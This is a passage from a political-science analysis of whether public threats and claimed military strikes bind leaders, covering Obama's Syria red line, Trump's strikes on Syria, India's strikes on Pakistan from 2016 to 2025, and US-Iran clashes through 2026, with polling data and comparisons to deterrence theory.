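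The statement had the loopholes that Snyder and Borghard would expect. For example, it did not specify how many weapons made "a whole bunch". Burns and Stravers (2020), in *Obama, Congress, and Audience Costs*, still call it an unambiguous threat, because officials and reporters treated it as one and the White House never withdrew it. In April 2013, the White House repeated the red line in letters to two senators.

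But Obama did soften it that month. American intelligence agencies had just concluded, with varying degrees of confidence, that someone had released the nerve agent sarin in Syria. Obama now said that proof would make him "rethink the range of options", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama’s ‘red line’ on Syria grows softer* (2013). When his officials decided that President Bashar al-Assad's forces had used chemical weapons on a small scale, the United States increased its aid to the rebels. Assad could reasonably have concluded that small attacks were safe.

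On August 21, 2013, Assad's forces used chemical weapons on the opposition-held suburbs of Ghouta, killing more than 1,000 people. Obama's red line had failed to deter Assad, whatever effect it had on Obama himself.

### Asking Congress

On August 30, Secretary of State John Kerry said that a response mattered deeply to American credibility. The next day, Obama announced that he would ask Congress to authorize a strike, though he said he had the authority to order one himself.

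Burns and Stravers argue that Obama didn't want to fight and asked Congress for approval because he expected it to refuse, which would shift the audience cost onto Congress. They point out that he bombed Libya in 2011 and the Islamic State militant group in 2014 without asking. His televised speech on September 10 repeatedly mentioned Iraq and Afghanistan, which was odd if he wanted to win votes for a new military operation. He also reportedly told advisers that a defeat in Congress would show that the hawks had no votes.

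None of this proves that Obama wanted to lose the vote in Congress. His adviser Ben Rhodes gives another motive for seeking it, that Obama wanted to end the country's permanent war footing and thought Republicans would make any operation impossible to sustain if he acted without Congress. On the advice of his lawyers and his national security adviser, Obama also kept open the option of striking even if Congress voted no, which he would have had little reason to do if he only wanted an excuse not to strike.

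Obama also tried to spread responsibility for the red line. *Fighting for Credibility* recounts that he and his senior officials had repeatedly stressed the need to reinforce his warning's credibility. But in early September, in remarks that Outlook India transcribed, he said, "I didn't set a red line; the world set a red line." He meant the treaty banning chemical weapons, and added that Congress had set one too by ratifying it.

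The red line may still have constrained Obama somewhat. He was reluctant to enter the war, yet he spent ten days publicly arguing for a strike, which he might not have done without his earlier statement. But an attack that killed more than 1,000 people would have put pressure on any president, and several of his advisers favored intervention on moral grounds.

### What the public objected to

Americans were unenthusiastic about the strike from the start. In a late August poll reported by Good Morning America, 50% supported and 40% opposed a mission limited to cruise missiles fired from ships, but 79% said Obama should be required to get approval from Congress first. After he asked Congress for approval, Gallup found that 51% opposed military action and 36% favored it, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. That was less support than Gallup had found for any of the wars in Iraq, Afghanistan,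 Kosovo and the Persian Gulf, according to the Washington Examiner's *Americans support Syria intervention less than Iraq, Afghanistan*.

Opposition to airstrikes grew as Obama made his case for them. The Pew Research Center (2013) found that the share of independents opposed rose from 50% to 66% in about a week. For the first time since early 2012, more people disapproved than approved of his overall performance.

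The timing of the fall in Obama's ratings helps show why they fell. The first three rows below come from Ipsos (2013), which asked whether people were satisfied with how Obama and his government were handling the crisis. The last row comes from YouGov (2013), which asked whether people approved of Obama's handling of it.

| Dates in 2013 | What was happening | Positive about Obama's handling |
|---|---|---|
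| August 30 to September 2 | Kerry argues for action and Obama turns to Congress | 41% |
| September 5 to 9 | Obama argues for a strike | 33% |
| September 6 to 10 | Russia offers a way out near the end of the survey | 35% |
| September 17 to 18 | Obama has accepted a disarmament agreement | 36% |

Most of the fall in Obama's rating on Syria came while he was still asking for permission to use force. Gallup attributed the low rating to public disagreement with his case for military action. He then called off the strike, and the polls show no sign of a second fall. The two pollsters did not ask identical questions, which could hide a change of a few points, but a drop like the 22 points in Levy and colleagues' experiment should have been visible.

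So the polls look more like evidence of a belligerence cost (disapproval of Obama for proposing force) than of an inconsistency cost (disapproval of him for breaking his word). But they can't separate either cost from a judgment that he had handled the situation badly, because people who disliked the proposed strike and people who thought his policy was confused would both have said they were dissatisfied.

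Burns and Stravers see signs that Obama lost little support because the public punished Congress instead. Between early September and the first week of October, his approval fell by four points among Republicans and rose by three among Democrats, leaving his overall rating unchanged. Approval of Congress fell from 19% in early September to 9% in November. But a budget dispute shut down much of the federal government on October 1, which is a much more likely reason for people to turn against Congress. The shutdown also makes Obama's own ratings harder to interpret. According to Gallup (2013), a strong majority of Republicans had opposed the strike, so they had little reason to punish him for calling it off.

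The Monkey Cage (2013), a political science blog, objected during the crisis that people who looked for audience costs in this way were using the wrong test. A leader may lose support even if the public is glad he didn't go to war. The right test is whether he wishes he had never made the threat, and the post argued that Obama's threat had plainly already done him some political harm.

Obama's red line probably hurt him politically, since without it he might not have had to ask for an unpopular strike. But that gave him little reason to carry out the threat, because a strike would not have won back the people who opposed it. The Marist Poll's *9/10* (2013) found that a majority didn't want Congress to approve the strike, and that opinion would be divided even if it did.

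### Did the threat disarm Syria?

On September 9, Kerry remarked that Assad could avoid an attack by giving up his chemical weapons. Russia, Assad's main ally, took up the idea, and within a week the United States and Russia had agreed on a plan to remove the weapons. Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons. Congress never held a full vote on the strike. In August 2014, Obama announced that the deadliest of Syria's declared chemical weapons had been destroyed.

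On this evidence, the threat worked, but later than intended and on a different demand. Singh (2016), in *Red Line Revisited*, reports that Obama was "very proud" of not striking and that administration officials credited the threat of force with opening the way to diplomacy. McManus (2013), in *Threats and Credibility*, suggested that asking Congress to approve a strike may even have made the threat more effective. With that approval, Obama could have fought for longer, so Assad may have feared a larger operation than Obama would have ordered alone.

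But when Russia made its offer, Congress looked likely to refuse to authorize a strike. If Assad was following the debate, he should have felt safer every day. He may have thought that Obama would strike without approval from Congress, which Obama had taken care not to rule out. Or Russia may have been more worried than Assad was, since a limited strike could have grown into an attempt to overthrow its ally.

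Complying also required less of Assad than it seemed to. He kept some of his chemical weapons and could partly replace those he gave up. The deal also gave his hold on power some protection. A critic writing for the Washington Institute argues that it made him an indispensable partner, since no one would seriously try to remove him while he was handing over weapons.

Political scientists distinguish compellence, a threat meant to make a target do something, from deterrence, a threat meant to stop it from acting. Compellence is supposed to be harder because everyone can see the target giving way. In an interview with Middlebury, where he teaches, Jeffrey Knopf noted that compellence proved easier than deterrence in Syria. *The Obama Administration and Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2020) describes the disarmament effort as a partial success that followed several failures of deterrence, the last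 of them at Ghouta.

*Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons* (Quillen, 2026) reviews a later book on the case by Knopf, Matthew Moran and Wyn Bowen. The three attribute the success largely to Russian diplomacy, which assured Assad that he could disarm without losing power. The United States couldn't easily give him that assurance because it had called for him to step down, and because Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, had given up his own weapons programs a few years before NATO helped to overthrow him.

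The agreement also helped Obama by letting him say that he had won a concession, as Quek describes when a rival unties a leader's hands. But it doesn't seem to have raised his ratings much. In late September, YouGov's *Poll Results* (2013) still found general disapproval of his handling of the crisis, and only 44% of Americans had heard a lot about the proposal for Syria to surrender its weapons.

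### Two claims of responsibility

On April 4, 2017, a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. United Nations and chemical weapons inspectors later held the Syrian government responsible. Two days after the attack, American ships fired 59 cruise missiles at the airfield where the United States said the attacking aircraft had come from.

In *Remarks on United States Military Operations in Syria from Palm Beach, Florida*, Trump (2017) announced that he had ordered "a targeted military strike" and said the United States had a vital interest in acting to "prevent and deter" the use of chemical weapons. The word "targeted" suggested that the strike was limited. The stated purpose implied that he might strike again, but in the announcement he promised no specific response to another chemical attack.

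This strike is hard to attribute to a commitment of Trump's own, since in 2013 he had publicly urged Obama not to attack Syria. If anything, he was reversing his earlier position. The sarin attack gave him a good excuse to change his mind, and striking also let him contrast himself with Obama.

A year later, on April 7, 2018, another attack killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus. Trump told Russia on Twitter that missiles "will be coming", then said the next day that an attack might be "very soon or not so soon at all", as Good Morning America (2018) reported. On April 13, the United States, Britain and France struck three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons program.

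This time Trump attached a condition, saying the allies were "prepared to sustain this response until the Syrian regime stops" using chemical weapons, according to the White House transcript. He had just described the response as military, economic and diplomatic, so sanctions could have satisfied what sounded like a promise of further raids. PBS (2018) reported that his meaning wasn't immediately clear. That same evening, however, Defense Secretary James Mattis called the operation a "one-time shot".

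### Did the first strike lead to the second?

Trump would have found it awkward to ignore the attack on Douma. He had bombed Syria for a similar attack a year earlier and said he did it to deter further attacks. If he did nothing, critics could accuse him of abandoning his own policy as well as Obama's. His tweet about the missiles added a second, more explicit commitment two days before the strike.

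The months between the two strikes count against this explanation. If claiming the first strike had committed Trump to responding to further chemical attacks with force, he should have struck again in November 2017. In an April 2018 summary, the White House mentioned reports of 30 separate chemical incidents since the first strike and stated that Assad's forces had used sarin again that November. Some of the reports may have been wrong, but the American government believed the sarin attack had happened and didn't launch a strike in response.

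Perhaps Trump was committed only to punishing attacks that killed many people and were caught on camera. When he announced the 2017 strike, he dwelt on dying children, and pictures from Douma reportedly moved him a year later. But those pictures might have led him to order the second strike even if he had never ordered the first. Britain and France joined the second strike, though neither had a strike of its own from April 2017 to stay consistent with.

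The first strike could also have made the second more likely without any audience cost. It showed American planners that they could hit Syria without Syria hitting back at American forces, which they would have learned whether or not Trump had claimed the strike. He could hardly have denied firing dozens of cruise missiles from American ships, so the effect of claiming the strike can't be separated from the effect of the strike itself in this case.

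American officers warned Russia before the 2017 strike, and in 2018 planners chose targets that reduced the danger to Russian forces. These precautions were sensible, but they made the strikes weaker signals of resolve. The United States showed that it would attack where it expected no serious retaliation, which gave Assad little reason to conclude that it would take the larger risks needed to remove him.

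### Why following through did not stop the attacks

Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, later found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib in February 2018. They reached the same conclusion about Douma, where they identified 43 people killed. By these findings, Syria used chemical weapons again within a year of a strike meant to deter their use. The findings took years, partly because Russia blocked the renewal of the earlier joint inquiry in November 2017.

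The 2017 strike may still have partly deterred Assad. Quillen notes that repeated chlorine attacks had drawn little international response, and that before Douma only sarin carried a serious risk of a military strike. Assad may therefore have concluded from the 2017 strike that only sarin would be punished, and kept mostly to chlorine. The OPCW found chlorine at Douma but no nerve agent, although American officials had initially suspected both. If Assad did draw that conclusion, Trump changed the rule after the attack by punishing chlorine as severely as sarin.

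The 2018 strike did little to clarify which chemical attacks would lead the United States to strike again. In September 2019, the American government announced that Syria had used chlorine that May in Latakia province. It didn't bomb Syria in response, even though Trump had promised to sustain the pressure until such attacks stopped. He had already ordered and publicly claimed two strikes, but he was still free not to order a third.

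According to Moran, Bowen and Knopf, American policymakers worried too much about their own credibility and too little about what Assad wanted. He cared most about staying in power and feared a rebel advance on Damascus more than an airstrike, so he was willing to risk the strike. In the island game's terms, he was sometimes an undeterrable challenger, so Trump's strikes could have been fully credible and still have failed to deter him. The strikes therefore support the fairly narrow conclusion that a state can follow through on its warnings without deterring the target.

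Quillen points out that this argument can explain almost anything, because it is tempting to infer from each sarin attack that Assad must have felt threatened. The argument fits the fact that he had stopped using chemical weapons by about 2020, when he seemed to have won the war. It has more trouble explaining why he didn't use them in late 2024, when rebels advanced on Damascus and overthrew him. Deterrence was probably not the reason, since the United States was making no deterrent threats at the time. The book suggests that his army was too weak and the collapse too quick, though Quillen wonders why he didn't at least try.

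## India and Pakistan, 2016 to 2025: claimed strikes between nuclear rivals

Pakistan can hit back at India, whereas Syria had little ability to hit back at the United States. India and Pakistan also both have nuclear weapons. India nevertheless attacked targets on Pakistan's side of their disputed border in September 2016, February 2019 and May 2025, and publicly claimed responsibility each time.

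India had retaliated before, but more quietly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), it had answered some earlier terrorist attacks with covert special forces raids or with artillery fire across the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries. Syed Ata Hasnain, a retired Indian general, writes that neither side ever claimed its raids across the line, and that the other side usually responded with a similar raid and denied it.

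| | September 2016 | February 2019 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 19 soldiers killed at Uri | 40 paramilitary police killed at Pulwama | 26 civilians killed at Pahalgam |
| What India said it hit | Militant "launch pads" near the Line of Control | A militant training camp at Balakot | Nine militant sites, some deep inside Pakistan |
| Pakistan's account | No raid took place | Indian jets fled and dropped their bombs in haste | India killed 40 civilians and lost six jets |
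| Pakistan's response | No announced attack | Air raid the next day | Drones, then missiles |
| Length | One night | Two days | Four days |
| How it stopped | India said it had finished | Pakistan returned a captured pilot | Ceasefire, with American help |

### How India limited its claims

Lieutenant General Ranbir Singh, the Indian army's head of military operations, announced the 2016 raids. In *Statement by Indian Army DGMO Lt Gen Ranbir Singh*, he said the army had acted to stop terrorists who were about to cross into India. He left India free to stop by announcing that the operations had ended and that "we do not have any plans for further continuation."

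In 2019, Indian jets bombed a camp belonging to Jaish-e-Mohammed, a Pakistan-based militant group that had claimed the Pulwama bombing. Dawn's *India claims to have struck 'biggest training camp of JeM in Balakot'* (2019) reported that, according to India's foreign secretary, the strike had killed many militants and no civilians. The Indian government's *Statement by the Spokesperson on India Pakistan Situation* (2019), republished by its embassy in Cairo, called the raid a "non-military counter-terrorism strike", meaning that it had not aimed at Pakistan's armed forces. But the statement also said that the strike had shown India's "firm resolve" to act against cross-border terrorism, which suggests that India was willing to strike again.

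Pakistan sent its own aircraft the next day. It shot down an Indian fighter in the air battle and captured the pilot, whom it returned on March 1.

The 2025 strikes were much larger. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reports that India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan for the first time and hit two cities in Punjab, the country's political heartland. An Indian spokesperson called the strikes "focused, measured, and non-escalatory". India avoided Pakistani military targets on the first night, including air defenses, and may have lost aircraft as a result.

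Pakistan sent drones over the next two nights, and India attacked radars in reply. On the night of May 9 to 10, Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles, and India struck at least 11 sites, including several air bases. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on the afternoon of May 10. Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff (2026) call the conflict an 88-hour war in *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor*.

The limits India placed on its claims made it easier for India to stop, though they didn't prevent retaliation in 2019 or 2025. After May 7, 2025, India said it would respond only to further Pakistani attacks, so it could accept Pakistan's offer to cease fire without breaking its word.

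### Denying that there was a raid

In 2016 the Pakistani army called India's claimed raids "an illusion being deliberately generated by India to create false effects" (Curtis 2016, *Indian Strikes against Pakistani Terror Bases*). The Wire reports that the army took a busload of foreign journalists to one of the places India had reportedly hit, and a television reporter found no signs of a raid. The army admitted losing a soldier but attributed his death to firing across the Line of Control.

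Pakistanis who believed the army's denial of the raids had no reason to demand a retaliatory attack on India, and those who doubted it had no official confirmation to cite. India made the denial easier by not releasing footage at the time. Business Standard's *Pakistan goes global to deny surgical strikes* raised the possibility that India had designed the raids to placate its own public without provoking Pakistan's military. India's claim could therefore commit India's leaders without forcing Pakistan's leaders to make an opposing commitment.

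An October 2016 column in The Hindu argued that this discretion had allowed the two countries' national security advisers to talk and agree to reduce tensions. The columnist doubted they could have done so if India had boasted as it did after its 2015 raid into Myanmar. But India's defense minister was already boasting, comparing the troops to Hanuman, a Hindu god who didn't know his own strength.

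Pakistan's denial may have resulted from its restraint rather than caused it. A government that has already decided not to retaliate has good reason to say nothing happened. The raids were also small enough to ignore, so Pakistan might not have retaliated even if it had confirmed them.

Pakistan's military spokesman announced the Indian incursion at Balakot before India did, as Opinio Juris' *“Surgical Strikes” Redux* (2019) noted a few hours later. He disputed the damage, saying the jets had "released payload in haste" while escaping. His account left Pakistan with fewer losses to avenge, but it still told the country that Indian aircraft had crossed the Line of Control and dropped bombs.

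In 2025 India said its attack had killed over 100 terrorists, while Pakistan said the dead were civilians, including 15 children. Pakistan's account was useful for winning sympathy abroad, but it made doing nothing very hard for Pakistan's leaders.

For *Public Opinion and Crisis Behavior in a Nuclearized South Asia*, Clary, Lalwani and Siddiqui surveyed 1,823 people in Pakistani Punjab. Respondents favored escalating over de-escalating after a provocation, and the researchers conclude that public pressure can encourage conflict even when a leader has made no effort to generate audience costs.

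Denial can also backfire when a government uses it to hide its own retaliation. Pakistan publicly denied its drone attacks until the last night of the 2025 fighting. India described its strikes on the morning of May 8 as a reply to the first of those attacks, but Pakistanis who believed their government's denial saw a second unprovoked attack. The Stimson Center reports that some of the Pakistani elite complained in private that the government should have hit back the night before, when it apparently had. Pakistan had taken the risk of retaliating without getting credit for it at home, so it still had to respond visibly.

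### Two governments that both won

Both governments declared victory after the 2025 ceasefire, and each had evidence. Pakistan said it had shot down six Indian jets, and the Stimson Center found support for up to four. India at first neither confirmed nor denied any losses. It pointed instead to its strikes on Pakistani air bases and released satellite images of the damage.

These accounts didn't have to be compatible, because a Pakistani who cared most about the air battle and an Indian who cared most about the air bases could each conclude that their own side had won. A leader whose voters think he has won doesn't incur an audience cost by ending the fighting.

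The 2019 fighting left similar room for disagreement. India said it had shot down a Pakistani jet, which Pakistan denied. India had also shot down one of its own helicopters, and its air force chief publicly called this a big mistake only in October, months after a general election.

BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) attributes the end of such crises partly to "mutual confidence", each side's trust that the other will not force it into either a humiliating defeat or nuclear escalation. Disputed claims probably help, because a government can suffer damage without having to admit humiliation.

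But a claimed victory isn't always enough for a government to stop fighting. Pakistan could have stopped on May 7, after announcing that it had shot down Indian jets. Its leaders apparently decided that this would not restore deterrence, and on May 9 the military's spokesman said that India "should take a hit".

It may also get harder for both sides to claim victory, because a government that keeps claiming strikes will be asked to prove them, and that proof makes it harder for the target to deny the damage. Opposition politicians in India questioned the evidence for the 2016 and 2019 strikes, as Asianet News Kannada's ten-year review of India's counterterrorism policy recalls, and foreign critics thought India had exaggerated the damage at Balakot. In 2025 the Indian air force made a particular effort to publish proof.

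The competing accounts may also cause trouble later. *One Year After Pahalgam* (Pervaiz, 2026) compares the two countries' narratives of the crisis to show how they could shape what comes next. If both militaries believe they won, both may be too confident next time.

### What Indians expect after the next attack

Each Indian strike went further than the last. ISAS's *India's New Counter-Terror Doctrine* describes how India showed in 2016 that it would cross the Line of Control, and in 2019 that it would hit Pakistan proper. According to the Stimson Center, people debated after the Pahalgam attack how India would strike rather than whether.

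Prime Minister Narendra Modi then made this expectation declared policy. In May 2025 he said "any future act of terror will be treated as an act of war", The Strategist reports. Defense Minister Rajnath Singh later called India's approach "deterrence by punishment" and cited all three operations as proof of its resolve, according to The Tribune's *Any terror attack from Pakistani soil will be considered ‘act of war’*.

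The first serious test of India's new policy came on November 10, 2025, when a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed at least 13 people. India called it a terrorist attack but did not blame Pakistan or strike. CSIS's *Understanding the Red Fort Attack in New Delhi* reports an allegation that Jaish-e-Mohammed carried out the bombing to avenge ten relatives of its leader. If this is correct, India suffered the kind of attack that the policy was meant to punish, and the 2025 strikes may have helped cause it.

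The policy had a loophole, because India decides whom to blame. Once an attack from Pakistan counts as an act of war, a prime minister who blames Pakistan must either fight or break a promise, so one who doesn't want to fight has good reason not to blame it. Modi had rarely been so careful about assigning blame before. The Caravan's *Why Modi did not go on a Pakistan-bashing spree* describes him blaming Pakistan for an earlier attack well before any evidence was available, and calls the promise to punish Pakistan a pillar of his political identity.

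Pakistan had made no comparable promise about terrorism, and it made accusations much more readily than India did. When a suicide bomber killed 12 people in Islamabad the day after the Red Fort explosion, Pakistan quickly blamed India, according to The Quint. In November 2026 its army accused India of financing and equipping insurgents who had killed two soldiers with drones, according to Infobae's *Pakistán denunció un ataque con drones que mató a dos soldados* (2026). India had rejected similar accusations before. Pakistan's army promised to keep fighting the insurgents but did not threaten to attack India.

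India may have stayed silent after the Red Fort explosion for other reasons. The bomber and an accomplice were from Kashmir, so India may have lacked good evidence against Pakistan. Analysts quoted in *India holding back on blaming Pakistan for Delhi blast* (Dutta, 2025) attributed the silence to the international fallout from the May fighting. Whatever the reason, Modi's promise did not force him to strike.

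Smaller attacks suggest that the policy also has an unstated threshold. On November 11, 2026, militants wounded three paramilitary police in Kashmir. Kakkar, in *India*, attributes the attack to Lashkar-e-Taiba and the Resistance Front, the group India had blamed for Pahalgam. Security forces tracked down and killed the gunmen inside Kashmir. In practice, "any" act of terror seems to mean one that kills many people and that India is willing to blame on Pakistan.

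The public commitments have nonetheless kept growing. On October 15, 2026, Rajnath Singh warned that another attack from Pakistan would draw an even stronger response, according to The New Indian Express' *Any future terror attack from Pakistan will draw stronger response* (2026). The next day, The Express Tribune's *Pakistan condemns Indian defence minister's remarks threatening military aggression* (2026) reported that Pakistan had promised a forceful response to any attack. If an attack on the scale of Pahalgam is traced to Pakistan, the two governments can't both keep these commitments without fighting.

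India has kept some freedom to choose how it responds even here. A week earlier, an Indian diplomat at the United Nations promised only a "fitting response" to terrorism (quoted in Prokerala's *'We will not bow to nuclear blackmail'*, 2026), which could mean almost anything.

### Other reasons for larger strikes

India's escalating strikes are consistent with hand-tying, but India also acquired better weapons. In 2019 its jets crossed the Line of Control. By 2025 it could hit targets across much of Pakistan with missiles and drones, and the Stimson Center found no evidence that any manned Indian aircraft entered Pakistani airspace. A government that can strike farther with less danger to its pilots may do so even if its voters don't expect a stronger response than last time.

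Better weapons can explain why the strikes grew, but they don't explain very well why India kept announcing them. Elections are a more plausible reason, because a government can gain votes by claiming a popular strike even if the claim does nothing to deter Pakistan. The Balakot strike took place about six weeks before voting began in the 2019 general election, and Modi's party won a larger majority. However, the party might have won anyway, and the other two strikes were not so close to a national election.

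In *The politics of surgical strikes*, Joshi (2018) agrees with D.S. Hooda, a retired general who complained that the 2016 raids were needlessly hyped. Joshi argues that hype aimed at a domestic audience undermines the military value of such strikes.

Modi's electoral incentives are hard to separate from audience costs. If voters would approve of a strike after any terrible attack, he gains by striking whether or not he struck last time.

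The available surveys don't show that past strikes or promises made inaction more politically damaging for Modi. In a study by Charaniya, an attack in Kashmir occurred during a survey of 1,113 people and made respondents more hawkish and much less favorable towards neighboring states. An attack can therefore raise public anger even if a leader has made no earlier promises. The Stimson Center's *Confidence and Nationalism in Modi's India* found that Indians were strongly confident that their government could defend them, but this does not show whether earlier strikes made them demand new ones.

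Outside mediation could also explain why both governments were willing to take such public risks. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Pakistan's nuclear weapons serve partly to bring in the United States to restrain India. If both sides expect Washington to step in before a crisis escalates too far, they can make tougher threats and larger attacks than they would if they had to end the crisis themselves.

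The end of the 2025 crisis gives this some support. On the morning of May 10, Pakistan announced a meeting of the body that oversees its nuclear weapons, then said three hours later that no meeting had been scheduled. Between the two statements, Secretary of State Marco Rubio's office released an account of his call with Pakistan's army chief. According to the account, Rubio offered American help in starting talks, which Pakistan wanted and India has long resisted.

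Rubio then told India that Pakistan was willing to stop. According to an Indian journalist close to the government, India's foreign minister replied that any proposal had to go through the two militaries' hotline. This let India say that Pakistan had asked for the ceasefire and that no outsider had mediated. Pakistan could welcome American involvement, and India denied agreeing to the broad talks Rubio announced.

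The mediator therefore made it less embarrassing for each leader to stop, which is similar to what Quek calls untying hands. Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* argues that India and Pakistan need an outside party because they may struggle to find a face-saving exit themselves. They wound down the 2016 crisis through their own security advisers, but Pakistan had denied the raid.

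### Did attacks on India become rarer?

Even if India's claims bound its leaders somewhat, they may not have deterred anyone, as in Syria. Ranbir Singh replied to Hooda's criticism by saying that the 2016 raids had sent Pakistan a message. Joshi wrote in December 2018 that the facts did not support this. Two months later, the Pulwama bombing killed about twice as many people as the attack at Uri.

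The record after Balakot looks better. More than six years passed before the Pahalgam attack, and Kakkar reports that the number of security personnel killed in Jammu and Kashmir fell from 56 in 2020 to 45 in 2021. But the violence could also have fallen because India tightened its control over the region in August 2019, or because the two armies agreed to a ceasefire along the Line of Control in February 2021.

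The Red Fort explosion came within six months of the 2025 strikes. Militants in Kashmir then killed far fewer Indian security personnel, four in 2026 up to November 22 compared with 16 in the same period of 2025. Kakkar notes that the toll had not been in single digits since 1989. She credits arrests and property seizures for the collapse in local recruitment.

India's home minister told Parliament that terrorist incidents fell from 7,217 between 2004 and 2014 to 2,242 in the following decade. The second period includes more than two years before the first claimed strike, so these totals can't show what the strikes changed.

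The strikes may have changed the kind of attacks India faces rather than the number. An unnamed Indian official quoted in *Operation Sindoor effect* (Nanjappa, 2026) said that Pakistan had since tried to hide its links to militants, for instance by recruiting home-grown groups. The official had an obvious reason to credit the operation, but if he is right, India's policy deters attacks that India can trace and gives militants' sponsors a reason to make the next one harder to trace.

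ORF, an Indian think tank, has published an argument that India should deny its strikes too, because openly claiming the 2016 and 2019 attacks showed Pakistan what to expect and let it prepare. But Pakistan would have learned most of that from the attacks themselves, since its army would almost certainly have noticed an air raid on Balakot.

Christine Fair, a scholar of Pakistan's army, doubts that strikes of this size can deter it. She told Scroll that the army sees the conflict with India as existential, and that the purpose of the 2025 strikes was "more illustrative than it was deterrence". In the island game's terms, Pakistan would be an undeterrable challenger, however firmly India had committed itself.

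Three cases can't settle whether India's strikes deterred later attacks. If major attacks on India happened at random, once every three years on average, and Indian strikes had no effect on them, the chance of a six-year gap after any one strike would still be about 14%. The chance of at least one such gap after three strikes would be about 35%. The long gap after Balakot is therefore weak evidence that the strike deterred attacks.

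India also never left a comparable strike unclaimed. Its older covert raids are the closest comparison, but they were smaller, and India carried them out under other governments and with other weapons. Between 2016 and 2025, the strikes, weapons and public promises grew together under one prime minister, who had wanted to punish Pakistan from the start.

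## Iran and the United States, 2020 to 2026: announced retaliation and claimed strikes on data centers

In January 2020 and June 2025, Iran and the United States also attacked each other openly and then stopped. Both times Iran retaliated publicly, but the Americans had enough warning that Iran's strikes killed nobody. In 2026 the two countries fought a war that neither a ceasefire nor a signed agreement ended, and Iran claimed strikes on commercial data centers, a new kind of target.

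### Two exchanges that stopped

On January 3, 2020, an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani near Baghdad's airport. He commanded the Quds Force, the branch of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) that works with militias abroad. The Pentagon claimed the killing within hours and said it was meant to deter future Iranian attacks. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, promised harsh revenge, and enormous crowds attended the funeral. President Trump then threatened to hit 52 Iranian sites if Iran attacked Americans or American property.

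Taken literally, these vows meant a long series of attacks. On January 8, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Ain al-Asad, an air base in western Iraq that housed American troops, and at a base near Erbil. It claimed the attack at once. Iraq's prime minister said Iran had notified him around the time the attack began. American commanders had their own intelligence and had already moved people into shelters or off the base.

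Khamenei needed a response that Iranians could see and Iran could admit to. A friendly militia might have killed more Americans with a roadside bomb, but Iran would have had to deny any part in it, and a denied attack can't fulfil a public vow of revenge. Missiles launched openly from Iran could fulfil it even if they hit mostly empty buildings. Iranian state television also reported 80 American deaths, which viewers could not check.

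Both governments then said they were finished. Foreign Minister Javad Zarif wrote that Iran had "concluded" its proportionate measures and did not want a war. Trump said that no Americans had been harmed and that Iran appeared to be standing down, and he responded with sanctions instead of military strikes. The reported lack of injuries gave him a good excuse for not carrying out his threat. Military doctors later diagnosed about 110 service members with traumatic brain injuries, but by then Trump had already told the country that the exchange was over.

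Iran may not have meant to spare American lives. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, said at the time that he thought the missiles were intended to kill. If he was right, the exchange stopped partly because American intelligence was good.

Iran's restraint was clearer in June 2025. The day after American aircraft bombed three of its nuclear sites, Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East. Its Supreme National Security Council presented the retaliation as complete by saying that Iran had fired as many missiles as the United States had dropped bombs. Iran had given notice of the attack, Qatar had closed its airspace, and the Americans had moved most of their aircraft.

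Trump called the response very weak and thanked Iran for the warning. He said that Iran had got it out of its system, and within hours he announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel. The Pentagon later confirmed that one missile had hit the base. Khamenei told Iranians that their country had slapped America in the face. Each leader described the attack in a way that gave him a reason to stop. Trump's thanks could have embarrassed Khamenei, but they also signaled to him that the United States would not hit back. This resembles what Quek calls untying hands.

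A public vow did not force the leader to do much damage in either case. Khamenei had promised revenge without saying how much, so he could choose a level the Americans would tolerate. A promise to kill a specific number of soldiers would have been much harder to keep without starting a war.

Warning the enemy probably weakens deterrence, though. An attacker that expects only a few missiles in return, announced in advance, has less to fear from attacking again. The United States and Israel bombed Iran eight months after Iran's attack on Al Udeid. They may have expected another mild response, but they had other reasons to attack, and we can't tell from the timing alone whether Iran's restraint encouraged them.

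### A war with no obvious place to stop

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Trump announced "major combat operations". The strikes killed Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him, according to the timeline in Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026). Iran and the United States agreed to a two-week ceasefire on April 8. In June they signed a preliminary agreement to end the war, and the United States lifted its naval blockade, according to ABC30's *US lifts blockade of Iran and Iranian supreme leader endorses direct talks* (2026).

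The agreement lasted less than a month. On July 8, the United States bombed Iran again after attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and Trump suspended the ceasefire. Iran reportedly rejected an American ceasefire proposal on July 23, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 24, 2026* (2026). By late August, Washington was working harder to isolate Iran's economy. In late November, it was blockading Iranian ports, talks had stalled, and clashes at sea continued.

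Iran could not have ended the 2026 war with one announced salvo. In 2020 and 2025, the United States made limited attacks and was ready to stop if Iran's response was tolerable. In February 2026 it began a campaign, so Iran had no reason to expect that a mild response would end the bombing. Iran's statements also changed. Zarif described Iran's retaliation as "concluded" in 2020, while the IRGC in 2026 usually promised something worse next time.

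### What Iran claimed and what was hit

The IRGC's claims about data centers were partly true, but it is often hard to tell how much of them was true. The table separates what Iran said from what others reported.

| Date in 2026 | Iran's claim | Company's or host's account | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | Deliberate drone attack on Amazon in Bahrain | Amazon: direct hits on two UAE sites, and a drone strike close to one in Bahrain | Confirmed by Amazon at all three |
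| April 2 | Amazon in Bahrain "attacked and destroyed" | Bahrain: fire at an unnamed company. Amazon: no comment | Reported by an unnamed source |
| April 2 | Strike on an Oracle data center in Dubai | Dubai: "fake news", then debris on a façade | Minor, on Dubai's account |
| July 21 | Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain "targeted and destroyed" | Bahrain: intercepted attacks. Amazon: no comment | Extensive in satellite images |

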